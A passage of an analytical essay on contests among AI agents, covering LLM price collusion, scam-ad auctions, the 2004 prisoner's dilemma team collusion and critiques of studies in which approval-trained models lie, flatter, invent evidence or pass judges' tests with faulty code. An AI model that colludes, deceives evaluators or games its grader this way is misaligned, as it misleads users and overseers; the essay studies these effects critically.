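Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that variety alone isn't a reliable cure. Lee tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly price and drove customers away.

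Markets that mixed Gemini with other models were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while mixed markets that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and Claude and DeepSeek profited by charging slightly less. Keppo and colleagues may therefore have found a weak result for four sellers partly because they used DeepSeek.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Oversight reduced the collusion, but less when the sellers were under urgent pressure. Sellers who coordinated more earned less overall, so an agent may collude even when it is bad at colluding.

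These experiments apply to an arena only if its entrants can all gain by competing less. Firms that all raise their prices can share a larger profit. Developers competing for one first place can't enlarge the prize, but they could all save money by bidding less for attention or spending less on their entries. If they did so without exchanging messages or signing an agreement, an organizer would have little evidence of collusion.

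### What a predicted click rewards

Paying by the click largely removes an honest seller's temptation to write misleading headlines. Multiplying by the click rate would otherwise seem to invite them, because people click on ads, as they do on search results, before seeing what is behind the link.

Suppose a click is worth $4 to a seller because one visitor in ten buys something that earns $40. With a click rate of 2%, the seller's score is 0.08. A misleading headline doubles the click rate to 4% but attracts no additional buyers. One visitor in twenty now buys, so a click is worth $2, the score is still 0.08, and the seller gains nothing from the extra clicks.

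If a fraudster takes $500 from one visitor in fifty, each click is worth $10 to them. With a click rate of 2%, the ad scores 0.20, twice A's score in the first example. The auction favors whoever earns the most from each view, whether or not the buyer benefits. In the selection model, the fraudster is an adversarial entrant.

Personalized predictions can make this worse by finding the people most likely to fall for a trick. People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Jeff Horwitz reported this for Reuters in November 2025, in an article available on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

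Platforms can correct for some of this by adding other signals to the score. Google checks the page that users reach after clicking, which a catchy headline can't improve. A platform can also subtract points for expected complaints. If 0.1% of viewers complain about the fraudulent ad and each complaint counts as $120, its score falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and A wins. But victims may take weeks to realize they have lost their money, and the advertiser could have opened a new account by then.

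### Advertisers who pay and still deceive

According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a better one. It also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. At exactly 95%, banning 20 advertisers would remove 19 fraudsters and one honest business. The threshold therefore implies that wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters stay. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 violations without losing their accounts.

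Below the threshold, Meta charges suspected fraudsters more, a practice it calls "penalty bids". The next table shows how the effect depends on the size of the penalty, using the fraudster with a score of 0.20 competing against A and B from the first example.

| Cut in the fraudster's score | Adjusted score | Winner | Price per click | Platform's income from 1,000 views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
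| None | 0.20 | Fraudster | $5.00 | $100 |
| 40% | 0.12 | Fraudster | $8.33 | $167 |
| 60% | 0.08 | A | $1.60 | $80 |

A moderate penalty leaves the fraudulent ad in place and earns the platform more money. Commentators at Lawfare, a website about law and security, also objected that Meta profits from the penalties scammers pay. Meta says that scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly in its tests, which suggests that it lost more revenue from the fraudsters who were pushed out than it gained by charging the rest more.

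Stricter enforcement works better, but it costs the platform revenue. In 2024, scams and other banned content brought in about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta says it always meant the team to be temporary. According to one of the documents, in early 2025 Meta also told staff who vet advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. The company denies that this was a hard limit.

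### Deposits as a price for approval

An arena could charge for attention too, by asking every entrant for a deposit. Suppose an entrant pays f, gets it back if the judges approve the entry and loses it if they don't. Approval is worth v to the entrant, and p is its chance of approval. Its expected gain is

p × v − (1 − p) × f.

This is positive only if p is greater than f/(v + f). With a deposit of 5 and a gain of 10, an entrant should enter only if its chance exceeds one third.

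A deposit costs good entrants less on average than a nonrefundable fee. A fee of 3.33 would also exclude everyone with a chance below one third, but an entrant with a 90% chance would pay the full 3.33. With the deposit, that entrant loses only 0.50 on average.

Deposits are most useful when entrants know something the judges don't. Someone who reports a software flaw, for example, may already have tested whether the attack works. If a made-up report takes a dollar's worth of effort and could earn $500, it needs only a 0.2% chance of success to break even. A $20 deposit would raise that to 4%. The deposit also gives people a reason to check what an AI has told them before passing it on to a volunteer.

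But the cutoff depends on what approval is worth to the entrant. With a deposit of 5, it varies enormously:

| Entrant | Value of approval | Lowest chance at which entering pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer with little to gain | 1 | 83% |
| Small developer | 10 | 33% |
| Fraudster or large company | 1,000 | 0.5% |

A flat deposit thus discourages volunteers most and fraudsters least. It would hardly have stopped Meta from testing 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. It also shuts out newcomers who underestimate their chances and people who can't spare the money, even if they are nearly certain to get it back. An organizer could waive the deposit for a newcomer's first entry, but would then have to stop people from repeatedly posing as newcomers.

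A deposit would sort entrants by expected approval, not quality, even if they all had the same resources and potential gain. Suppose X charged AI writers on Community Notes a deposit of 2, kept it if the note wasn't rated helpful, and a helpful note was worth 10 to its writer. A note would then be worth submitting only if its chance of being rated helpful was above 16.7%. At AI writers' past success rates, an average note (18.0%) would clear that threshold, but an average note on politics (15.8%) or war (13.2%) would not, however accurate it was. A false note with a 50% chance of fooling the raters would have an expected gain of 4.

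Approval reflects quality better when reviewers check entries carefully, and a deposit can help by reducing the number of entries, which leaves more time for each. The organizer must decide who receives the lost deposits. Reviewers who keep them profit from rejecting good work, while an organizer that keeps them profits from attracting hopeless entries, much as a platform can profit from penalty bids. Paying reviewers a flat fee per entry, whatever their verdict, would avoid the first problem, and giving any surplus to an unrelated charity would avoid the second.

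## The 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament and teams of colluding entries

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, cooperating can earn a player more points overall because the other player can punish a defection in later rounds.

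Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and every program played every other. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both of his tournaments, which had 14 and 63 entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and the researchers concluded that the original field had been especially favorable to it. These tournaments and their 2004 successor scored entries with a fixed payoff table and used no human judges.

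### How one team took the first three places

The 2004 tournament marked the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work and had 223 entries. The organizers, led by the computer scientist Graham Kendall, allowed each entrant to submit several programs. A team from the University of Southampton won with programs that "collude, rather than compete with each other", according to the university's announcement, Lewis's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (2004).

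Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reported that the team had submitted 60 programs. But the team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), describes four groups of 28, or 112 programs, just over half the field.

The programs couldn't exchange messages, so they identified each other by their opening moves. Rogers, Dash and colleagues report in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination* that the 2004 entries used a code of seven moves. In one league, noise sometimes turned a cooperation into a defection or the reverse. The seven moves carried four bits of information, and the redundancy let a partner correct one altered move. If noise alters one move in ten, both partners read the code correctly 72% of the time, compared with 23% if all seven moves had to arrive unaltered in both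 directions.

Each group had one leader, and the rest were helpers. A helper that recognized its leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points a round and the helper nothing. Helpers always defected against outsiders. Leaders and helpers had different codes, which made it harder for an outsider to pose as a leader. A helper also kept checking that a supposed teammate behaved as expected, and began to defect if it didn't.

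In the league with standard rules, Southampton's best three programs scored 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. Slany and Kienreich, a rival team at the Technical University of Graz, give these figures in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The best program from outside the Southampton team scored 100,611, so the winner's margin was 16%. Rogers and colleagues give a margin of 13%, probably for the noisy league. Grossman reported that many of Southampton's other programs finished at the bottom of the table.

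It's less clear that all 112 Southampton programs always defected against outsiders. The Graz team's best individual program scored 100,604, or about 503 points per round summed across all its opponents, if games averaged 200 rounds as Slany and Kienreich assume. If 112 opponents had always defected, it could have earned only about 112 points per round from them. It would then have needed an average of 3.5 points per round from each of the others, which is implausible for a program that mostly plays tit for tat. Either many of Southampton's programs didn't always defect against outsiders, or the games were longer.

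### Why a leader beats a good player

Steady cooperation pays 3 points a round, and a leader earns 5 from each helper. Suppose a field of 101 programs contains one leader, 20 helpers and 80 outsiders. The outsiders cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them, and the leader cooperates with the outsiders. Ignoring the opening moves, the average scores per round are:

| Behavior of the helpers | Leader | Each outsider | Each helper |
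| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate with everyone, and the leader doesn't exploit them | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Let the leader exploit them, cooperate with everyone else | 3.40 | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Let the leader exploit them, defect against outsiders | 3.40 | 2.60 | 1.37 |

In the last row, half of the leader's advantage comes from its own higher score and half from the outsiders' lower scores. A helper loses almost nothing by serving the leader, since it gives up points in only one game out of 100. Its score falls sharply because it defects against the outsiders, who then defect in return. The team averages only 1.47, far below the outsiders, but the tournament rewarded the best single program.

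The leader doesn't even have to play well. With 20 helpers that attack outsiders, it finishes ahead as long as it earns more than about 2 points a round from outsiders, who earn 3 from each other. Slany and Kienreich derive a general formula for the number of helpers that makes up for a given weakness. If A is what a good player earns from ordinary opponents, B is what the leader earns from them, and n is the size of the field, the leader needs more than

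n × (A − B) / (4 + A − B)

helpers under these payoffs. The number needed grows in proportion to the field, but it shrinks to almost nothing as B approaches A.

Rogers and colleagues simulated tournaments in which a small team, made up of a leader and its helpers, played against 18 other programs. When noise altered one move in ten, a leader with two helpers won 86% of tournaments, and one with four helpers won 96%. The leader played tit for tat against programs outside its team. An ordinary tit for tat program came 11th out of 23 in the field with four helpers, so the helpers accounted for nearly all of the difference between 11th place and first.

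The helpers in those noisy simulations took second to fifth place. A random defection can set off a long series of reprisals between two ordinary programs, but teammates that have recognized each other ignore it. The helpers gained more points by avoiding these reprisals than they lost to their leader. Looking for entries that sacrifice their own scores is therefore not a reliable way to detect a team, and a rule that removes the lowest scorers may not break one up.

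### A clever win or a flaw in the rules

Kendall told Grossman that nothing in the rules forbade the tactic, but he conceded that the multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the strategy would have beaten tit for tat in the original version. Slany and Kienreich, who lost to Southampton that year, also defended team play, on the grounds that the organizers had said cooperating strategies could enter.

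Critics mostly objected that the win had little to do with the game. In a comment on Bertram's blog post *Iterated PD* (2004), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that the win depended on the tournament rewarding only the top places, because the team's average score was apparently low. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that soldiers and martyrs also sacrifice themselves in contests where the winner takes most of the reward. Patri Friedman replied that those sacrifices use up resources, whereas Southampton's extra entries used none, and he called this a design flaw.

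The team broke no rule, but the main problem, which Friedman's reply identifies, is that the organizers were giving away something valuable, the power to change the field in which everyone else competed. The leader played tit for tat against outsiders, so its victory provides no evidence of a better way to play against them. The helpers may also have distorted the ranking of honest entrants. The best outsider was GRIM, a standard program that defects forever after its opponent defects once. Slany and Kienreich attribute its high place partly to the large number of Southampton programs that always defected, because GRIM cooperates with such opponents for only one round.

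### Limits on entries and false identities

The Graz team submitted 11,110 numbered clones to serve one leader, but the organizers admitted only one of them. Slany and Kienreich estimated that 100 more helpers would have given their leader 43% more points than Southampton's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the organizers set up two tournaments for 2005, one with a single entry per author and another with teams of up to twenty. The limit made teams more equal but didn't discourage them, and many more researchers entered teams after seeing Southampton win. In the league without noise, three different teams held three of the top four places, and a Graz program with 20 helpers won. Southampton won the noisy league again, using a longer code of 15 moves that could survive three errors. Jennings, who led the Southampton team, had already told Grossman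 that about 20 programs would have been enough in 2004.

A limit on entries per person also requires organizers to know who each entrant is. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich entered a second set of colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu. They sent the entry from a free email account and added spelling mistakes to make it more believable. The organizers apparently didn't notice, and one of these programs came fifth in a 2005 league. Checking identity documents would have stopped the fake entry, but not a team with many willing friends. Slany, who taught 750 students a year, noted that all of them could in theory have submitted programs for him.

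Searching for collusion in the moves can produce false accusations. In the 2005 league for single entries, Slany and Kienreich suspected a few low-ranked programs that kept cooperating while the winner defected against them. But those programs also kept cooperating while Slany and Kienreich's own entry defected, even though it had no arrangement with them. Slany and Kienreich concluded that the winner had most likely not colluded either. Both top programs probably triggered the behavior by accident, with ordinary moves meant to repair cooperation.

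Slany and Kienreich also proved that no general procedure can detect collusion between programs from their code. Their definition asks whether, after a certain number of moves, one program will defect for a given stretch while the other cooperates. A procedure that always answered this correctly could also determine whether any given program ever stops running, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The proof needs programs that may run forever, so it doesn't rule out detecting this behavior in a tournament with a time limit. Organizers can play every pair and record which programs give points away, though they can't tell from that record whether the developers planned it.

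### Changing what other entrants can affect

A team like Southampton's needs several entries, a way for them to recognize each other, and a score that depends on how other entrants behave. Organizers have had little success preventing the first two, so changing the scoring is more promising.

One proposal was to repeat the tournament and drop low scorers along the way, so that the leader would lose its helpers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that helpers that sacrifice themselves would die out quickly in an evolutionary setting. But in the noisy simulations by Rogers and colleagues, where helpers scored well, dropping the program with the lowest running total after each round made the team stronger, and a leader with two or more helpers won every time.

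Later contests for AI agents have more often controlled who plays whom. Organizers have run open contests using Melting Pot and Concordia, two test suites that Google DeepMind developed for groups of interacting agents. An entry in these suites can play alongside agents that the organizers supply instead of other people's entries. A developer who submits 100 helpers then gains nothing in the game itself, because the helpers never play with the entry they are meant to help. Melting Pot also places several copies of the same entry in some games and averages their scores, so sacrificing one copy's points to help another works only if their total score rises.

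A scoring rule can also remove most of the benefit of collusion. In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, a point from a weak program counted as much as a point from a strong one. Chatbot Arena's scores account for the opponent's strength, so beating a weak rival as often as expected doesn't raise a score. A helper that is bad against everyone is therefore almost no help. To raise the leader's score, it would have to lose to the leader more often than its results against other chatbots predict.

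### Teams when people are the judges

A helper chatbot on Chatbot Arena could not easily lose to its leader on purpose, because it doesn't see its opponent's answer and can't tell when it is facing its leader. The voters see both answers, so vote rigging relies on people recognizing a favored model's style.

Where entrants can judge each other, they can use almost the same tactic that Southampton's helpers used in 2004, praising their teammates and marking down everyone else through ratings instead of moves. Community Notes prevents AI accounts from doing this by letting them write notes but not rate them. Deep Funding would make it possible if its organizers adopted Niemerg's idea of requiring evaluations from the projects themselves. Its clone-resistant reward rule wouldn't help, because these judges would be corrupting the answers that the rule treats as correct.

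Entrants can also avoid hurting each other's results without a judge's help. Two note-writing accounts with the same operator could each skip posts the other has already covered, so they don't compete for the same ratings. This may even benefit raters, who then see fewer duplicates. Coordination becomes harmful if both accounts add notes to posts where a rival has written a good one and take ratings away from it.

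A decoy can help another entry without the two recognizing each other. For example, when a committee is choosing between two plans of similar merit, the party behind one of them can add a slightly worse and more expensive copy of its own plan. The copy can't win, but it makes the original look better by comparison. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. It works best when judges see all the options side by side, but Chatbot Arena shows only two answers at a time. With 190 chatbots paired at random, a favored model would meet its decoy in about one in 190 of its battles.

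A more practical use of sacrificial entries is to gather information. X sets each AI account's quota according to that account's record. An operator could use one account to try risky notes, learn from the ratings which kinds succeed, and have a second account write only those. The first account's bad record would shrink only its own quota to a tiny one, so the second could keep a good record and a large quota. The experiment would also take up the time of the human raters.

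### Whether language models recognize their copies

Southampton's programs needed a code to recognize each other because a move in the prisoner's dilemma carries little information. Text carries far more, so language models might recognize copies of themselves by their style, even if their developers hadn't arranged it.

Recognition can also arise without anyone designing it. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) reports that such mechanisms emerged in a simulated evolutionary process with 164 prisoner's dilemma strategies. Those strategies were not language models, but the finding suggests that a ban on prearranged signals could miss signals that agents acquire in training.

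For language models, there is better evidence of favoritism than of recognition. Arena found that AI judges favor their own answers, but this doesn't show whether they recognize them. A model that tends to write short, confident answers may prefer such answers whoever wrote them. To separate favoritism toward itself from a preference for its style, researchers could swap the labels and tell the judge that a rival's answer is its own. The judge would be favoring itself if its preference followed the label. If it still preferred the text it wrote, style would be the more likely cause, although the judge might also have realized the label was false.

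Either cause favors entrants built on the same model as the judge. But when models competed directly in Lee's pricing experiments, some mixed groups colluded more than groups of identical models.

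## Experiments on agents trained to win an audience

In a live arena, nobody can see how an entrant would have behaved if it hadn't needed approval. An experiment comes closer, because researchers can train an agent on an audience's choices and compare what it writes before and after. The results can look like proof that competition makes AI dishonest, but that conclusion combines three claims:

- Competition selects for persuasiveness. This holds if agents rewarded for winning get better at winning without getting better at the task.
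- Persuasiveness costs accuracy. This holds if the changes that make agents more convincing also make them less truthful.
- Rivalry adds something of its own. This holds if agents that compete for approval behave worse than agents trained on approval with no competitor.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

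OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 simulated people. Each had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, the model being trained wrote two pitches and the audience voted. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the winning pitch and the reasoning it had written before that pitch. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two pitches.

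El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. In the sales task, a trained Llama model won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version, when an even match would give 50%. The abstract describes this 6.3-point difference as a 6.3% increase in sales, although the experiment involved no actual purchases.

El and Zou measured misconduct by having GPT-4o answer a fixed question about every text. The table shows the percentage of texts GPT-4o flagged, averaged over three checks.

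| Behavior | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
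| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, but that is an increase from 9 to about 15 pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49 with text feedback, a rise too large to plausibly be chance. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by 29%, even though the audience preferred the trained version.

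The table's consistency is better evidence than any single row. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more rises would happen about 1% of the time, although the ten results aren't fully independent.

This pattern was weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models mostly won by larger margins with this audience than with the first. Misrepresentation again increased by an average of 18.0%, and populism by 19.3%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

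The abstract also pairs gains with harms from different training runs. The next table shows each pair beside the results of the run that produced the gain.

| Task | Pair in the abstract | Results of the run with that gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more misrepresentation | 5.7% more misrepresentation (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | 26.2% more disinformation, 8.5% more populism (Llama, text feedback) |
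| Social media | 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation | The same (Qwen, text feedback) |

The corrected sales result is much weaker, while the election result is slightly stronger for disinformation and weaker for populism.

### Whether the misconduct helped the models win

The misconduct that El and Zou measured explains very little of the models' success. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 percentage points, while misrepresentation rose by 0.32 points, or about three pitches in 1,024. Even if misrepresentation raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100% for each of those pitches, it would add only 0.16 points to the win rate. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, while its win rate rose by 0.08 points.

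El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and misconduct in eight of the ten combinations. But each correlation is based on at most three data points, the untrained model and its two trained versions.

The questions put to GPT-4o could also miss a lot. The disinformation question asked whether a text contained numbers that weren't in the source. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim without numbers. The misrepresentation question asked whether a pitch recommended or justified deceptive practices, which is an indirect test of whether the pitch itself was false. Populist language isn't necessarily inaccurate.

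Human labels matched GPT-4o's answers in 18 of 20 cases for four of the five questions, and in 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. But these samples contained equal numbers of good and bad texts, and ten honest pitches are too few to detect a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate alone would produce as many flags as Qwen had before training.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Participants saw two pitches for the same product, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and chose the one that made them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience.

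El and Zou give a p-value of 0.00016, but their test treats all 925 choices as independent. The choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches, and people comparing the same two texts tend to agree. If choices on the same pair had a correlation of 0.15, the result would barely reach the usual 5% threshold.

The training probably made the pitches more appealing to real people. But the participants couldn't check the pitches against the product descriptions, and nobody measured whether the new pitches were more useful to a buyer. If the new pitches were more appealing because they were clearer, the selection model would count that as quality rather than persuasiveness, so the results only partly support even the claim that competition selects for persuasiveness.

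### Bidders who can lie without being caught

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a much stronger incentive to lie. In each of its 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile with its true skills, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders say. It also plays an auditor, who can see the profiles and counts false claims. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time.

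After a session, one of the agents reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once, and the underlying model doesn't change. Ying and colleagues tested six models this way. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won and lied more often.

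However, between 84% and 94% of the agents' sessions contained at least one false claim before any revision, so the experiment mostly shows already deceptive agents making more false claims per session.

The starting figures are also hard to interpret. The client's instructions require a winner every time, yet none of the six models won more than 10% of its contests as first bidder or 4% as second bidder. In an even contest each bidder should win half the time, so GPT-5's final win rate of 48% would be unremarkable. When each bidder speaks only once, the share of sessions with lies should equal the share of turns with lies, but for GPT-5 these were 94% and 64%.

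Ying and colleagues write that agents drift toward deception even where honest strategies remain viable, but their detailed example doesn't offer much of an honest strategy. A client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. The junior developer would charge at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bidder has to admit missing a strict requirement, while a dishonest one can promise to meet it because the contest ends before any work begins.

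In a smaller test with ten scenarios, the researchers told some agents not to lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest, but this doesn't show that honesty wins, because the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that weren't given this instruction.

Ying and colleagues also tried strategies from one scenario in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with strategies developed when encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67% with its supposedly honest strategy. This is unsurprising because promising whatever the client asks for works for any contract, whereas an honest bid depends on what the bidder can do.

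### Debaters threatened with removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without rivalry. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a question over several rounds. In one version, the models were told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. The ordinary version had no such threat.

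An AI judge rated how much the debaters exaggerated, provoked, flattered and attacked. The researchers combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score. For tasks without a correct answer, another AI system checked claims against web searches and gave a factuality score from 0 to 1.

| Task | Version | Over-competition | Factuality or accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.50 |
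| | Threat of removal | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| | Threat and a fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Threat of removal | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| | Threat and a fair judge | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Factual questions | Ordinary | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| | Threat of removal | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Threat and a fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Honest strategies could win here, especially on the factual questions, where the best contribution is a correct answer. Over-competition also rose least on those questions. The fair judge, an AI that commented on each proposal's quality after every round, improved behavior on all three tasks. But it halved accuracy on the factual questions, perhaps because its comments made the debaters settle on an answer too early.

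Some of the drop in factuality may come from debates drifting off topic, which happened in 80.7% of the debates on persuasive essays with the threat and 14.7% without it. Claims about a rival's proposal are hard to confirm with a web search. Drift can't explain the whole drop, because it became less common in the debates on research proposals while factuality still fell.

The type of judge also affected the debaters' tactics. When the judge favored certain debaters regardless of what they wrote, flattery increased. When the debaters themselves voted on the worst proposal, they behaved better overall, but as the rounds went on they increasingly gave rivals bad reviews to protect themselves.

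This is direct evidence that instructions to compete can make models less truthful. But the instructions included both a rival and a threat of removal, and the models may have been acting out the hostile contest the prompt described. A version that threatened to remove any debater below a fixed standard would separate the effect of the threat from that of the rivalry.

### Human judges who can't see the evidence

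Before any of these contests, researchers had used human judges to test how approval affects honesty. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people to judge the models' output. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program.

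Judges of the reading task had three minutes and could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Computing students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong answers:

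| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Model of judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests of the program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

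A later reanalysis found serious problems in the training setup of this experiment, which had looked like clear evidence that training on approval selects for persuasiveness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, the text given to the model wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

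Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correct answers. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the full stories accounted for most of the improvement.

The original study's lead author told the researchers who did the reanalysis that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had other help in checking the arguments. The reanalysis covered only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluations. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, a less severe flaw.

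A narrower finding still holds, and it matters for arenas. When a model can't improve its answers and the source of its reward can't check them, training can only make the answers more convincing. But if the model has the information it needs, being right can be the easier way to win. Chatbot Arena voters who don't know the answers to their own questions are in a similar position to the reward model that never saw the story.

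### More facts, more of them false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of persuasion and accuracy, found a trade-off between the two, though not because false claims are more convincing. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An AI system with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

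In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. X's Community Writer similarly chooses among its drafts by predicted approval.

The next table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

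| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the reply with the best prediction (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a large Llama model to use made-up information | −0.73 | −2.51 |

The persuasion effects in the second and fourth rows could be chance. The fourth row is the most informative because it separates lying from everything else that makes a chatbot persuasive. Chatbots permitted to invent facts made more false claims but were not detectably more persuasive.

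Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. False claims had no extra advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. That is roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

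Among models that had received the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the trade-off wasn't universal. In the selection model, a trade-off means that quality and persuasiveness have a negative covariance. Adding entrants is harmful only if that covariance is larger in magnitude than the variance of quality.

If false claims are mainly a by-product of making many claims, an arena could penalize the false ones without making entries much less persuasive. But someone would have to check the claims, which is a lot of work when a chatbot makes 22 of them in a few minutes of conversation.

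### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training can also teach a model to seek the judge's approval directly. A model that does good work for its own sake and one that seeks only a high grade behave identically when the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

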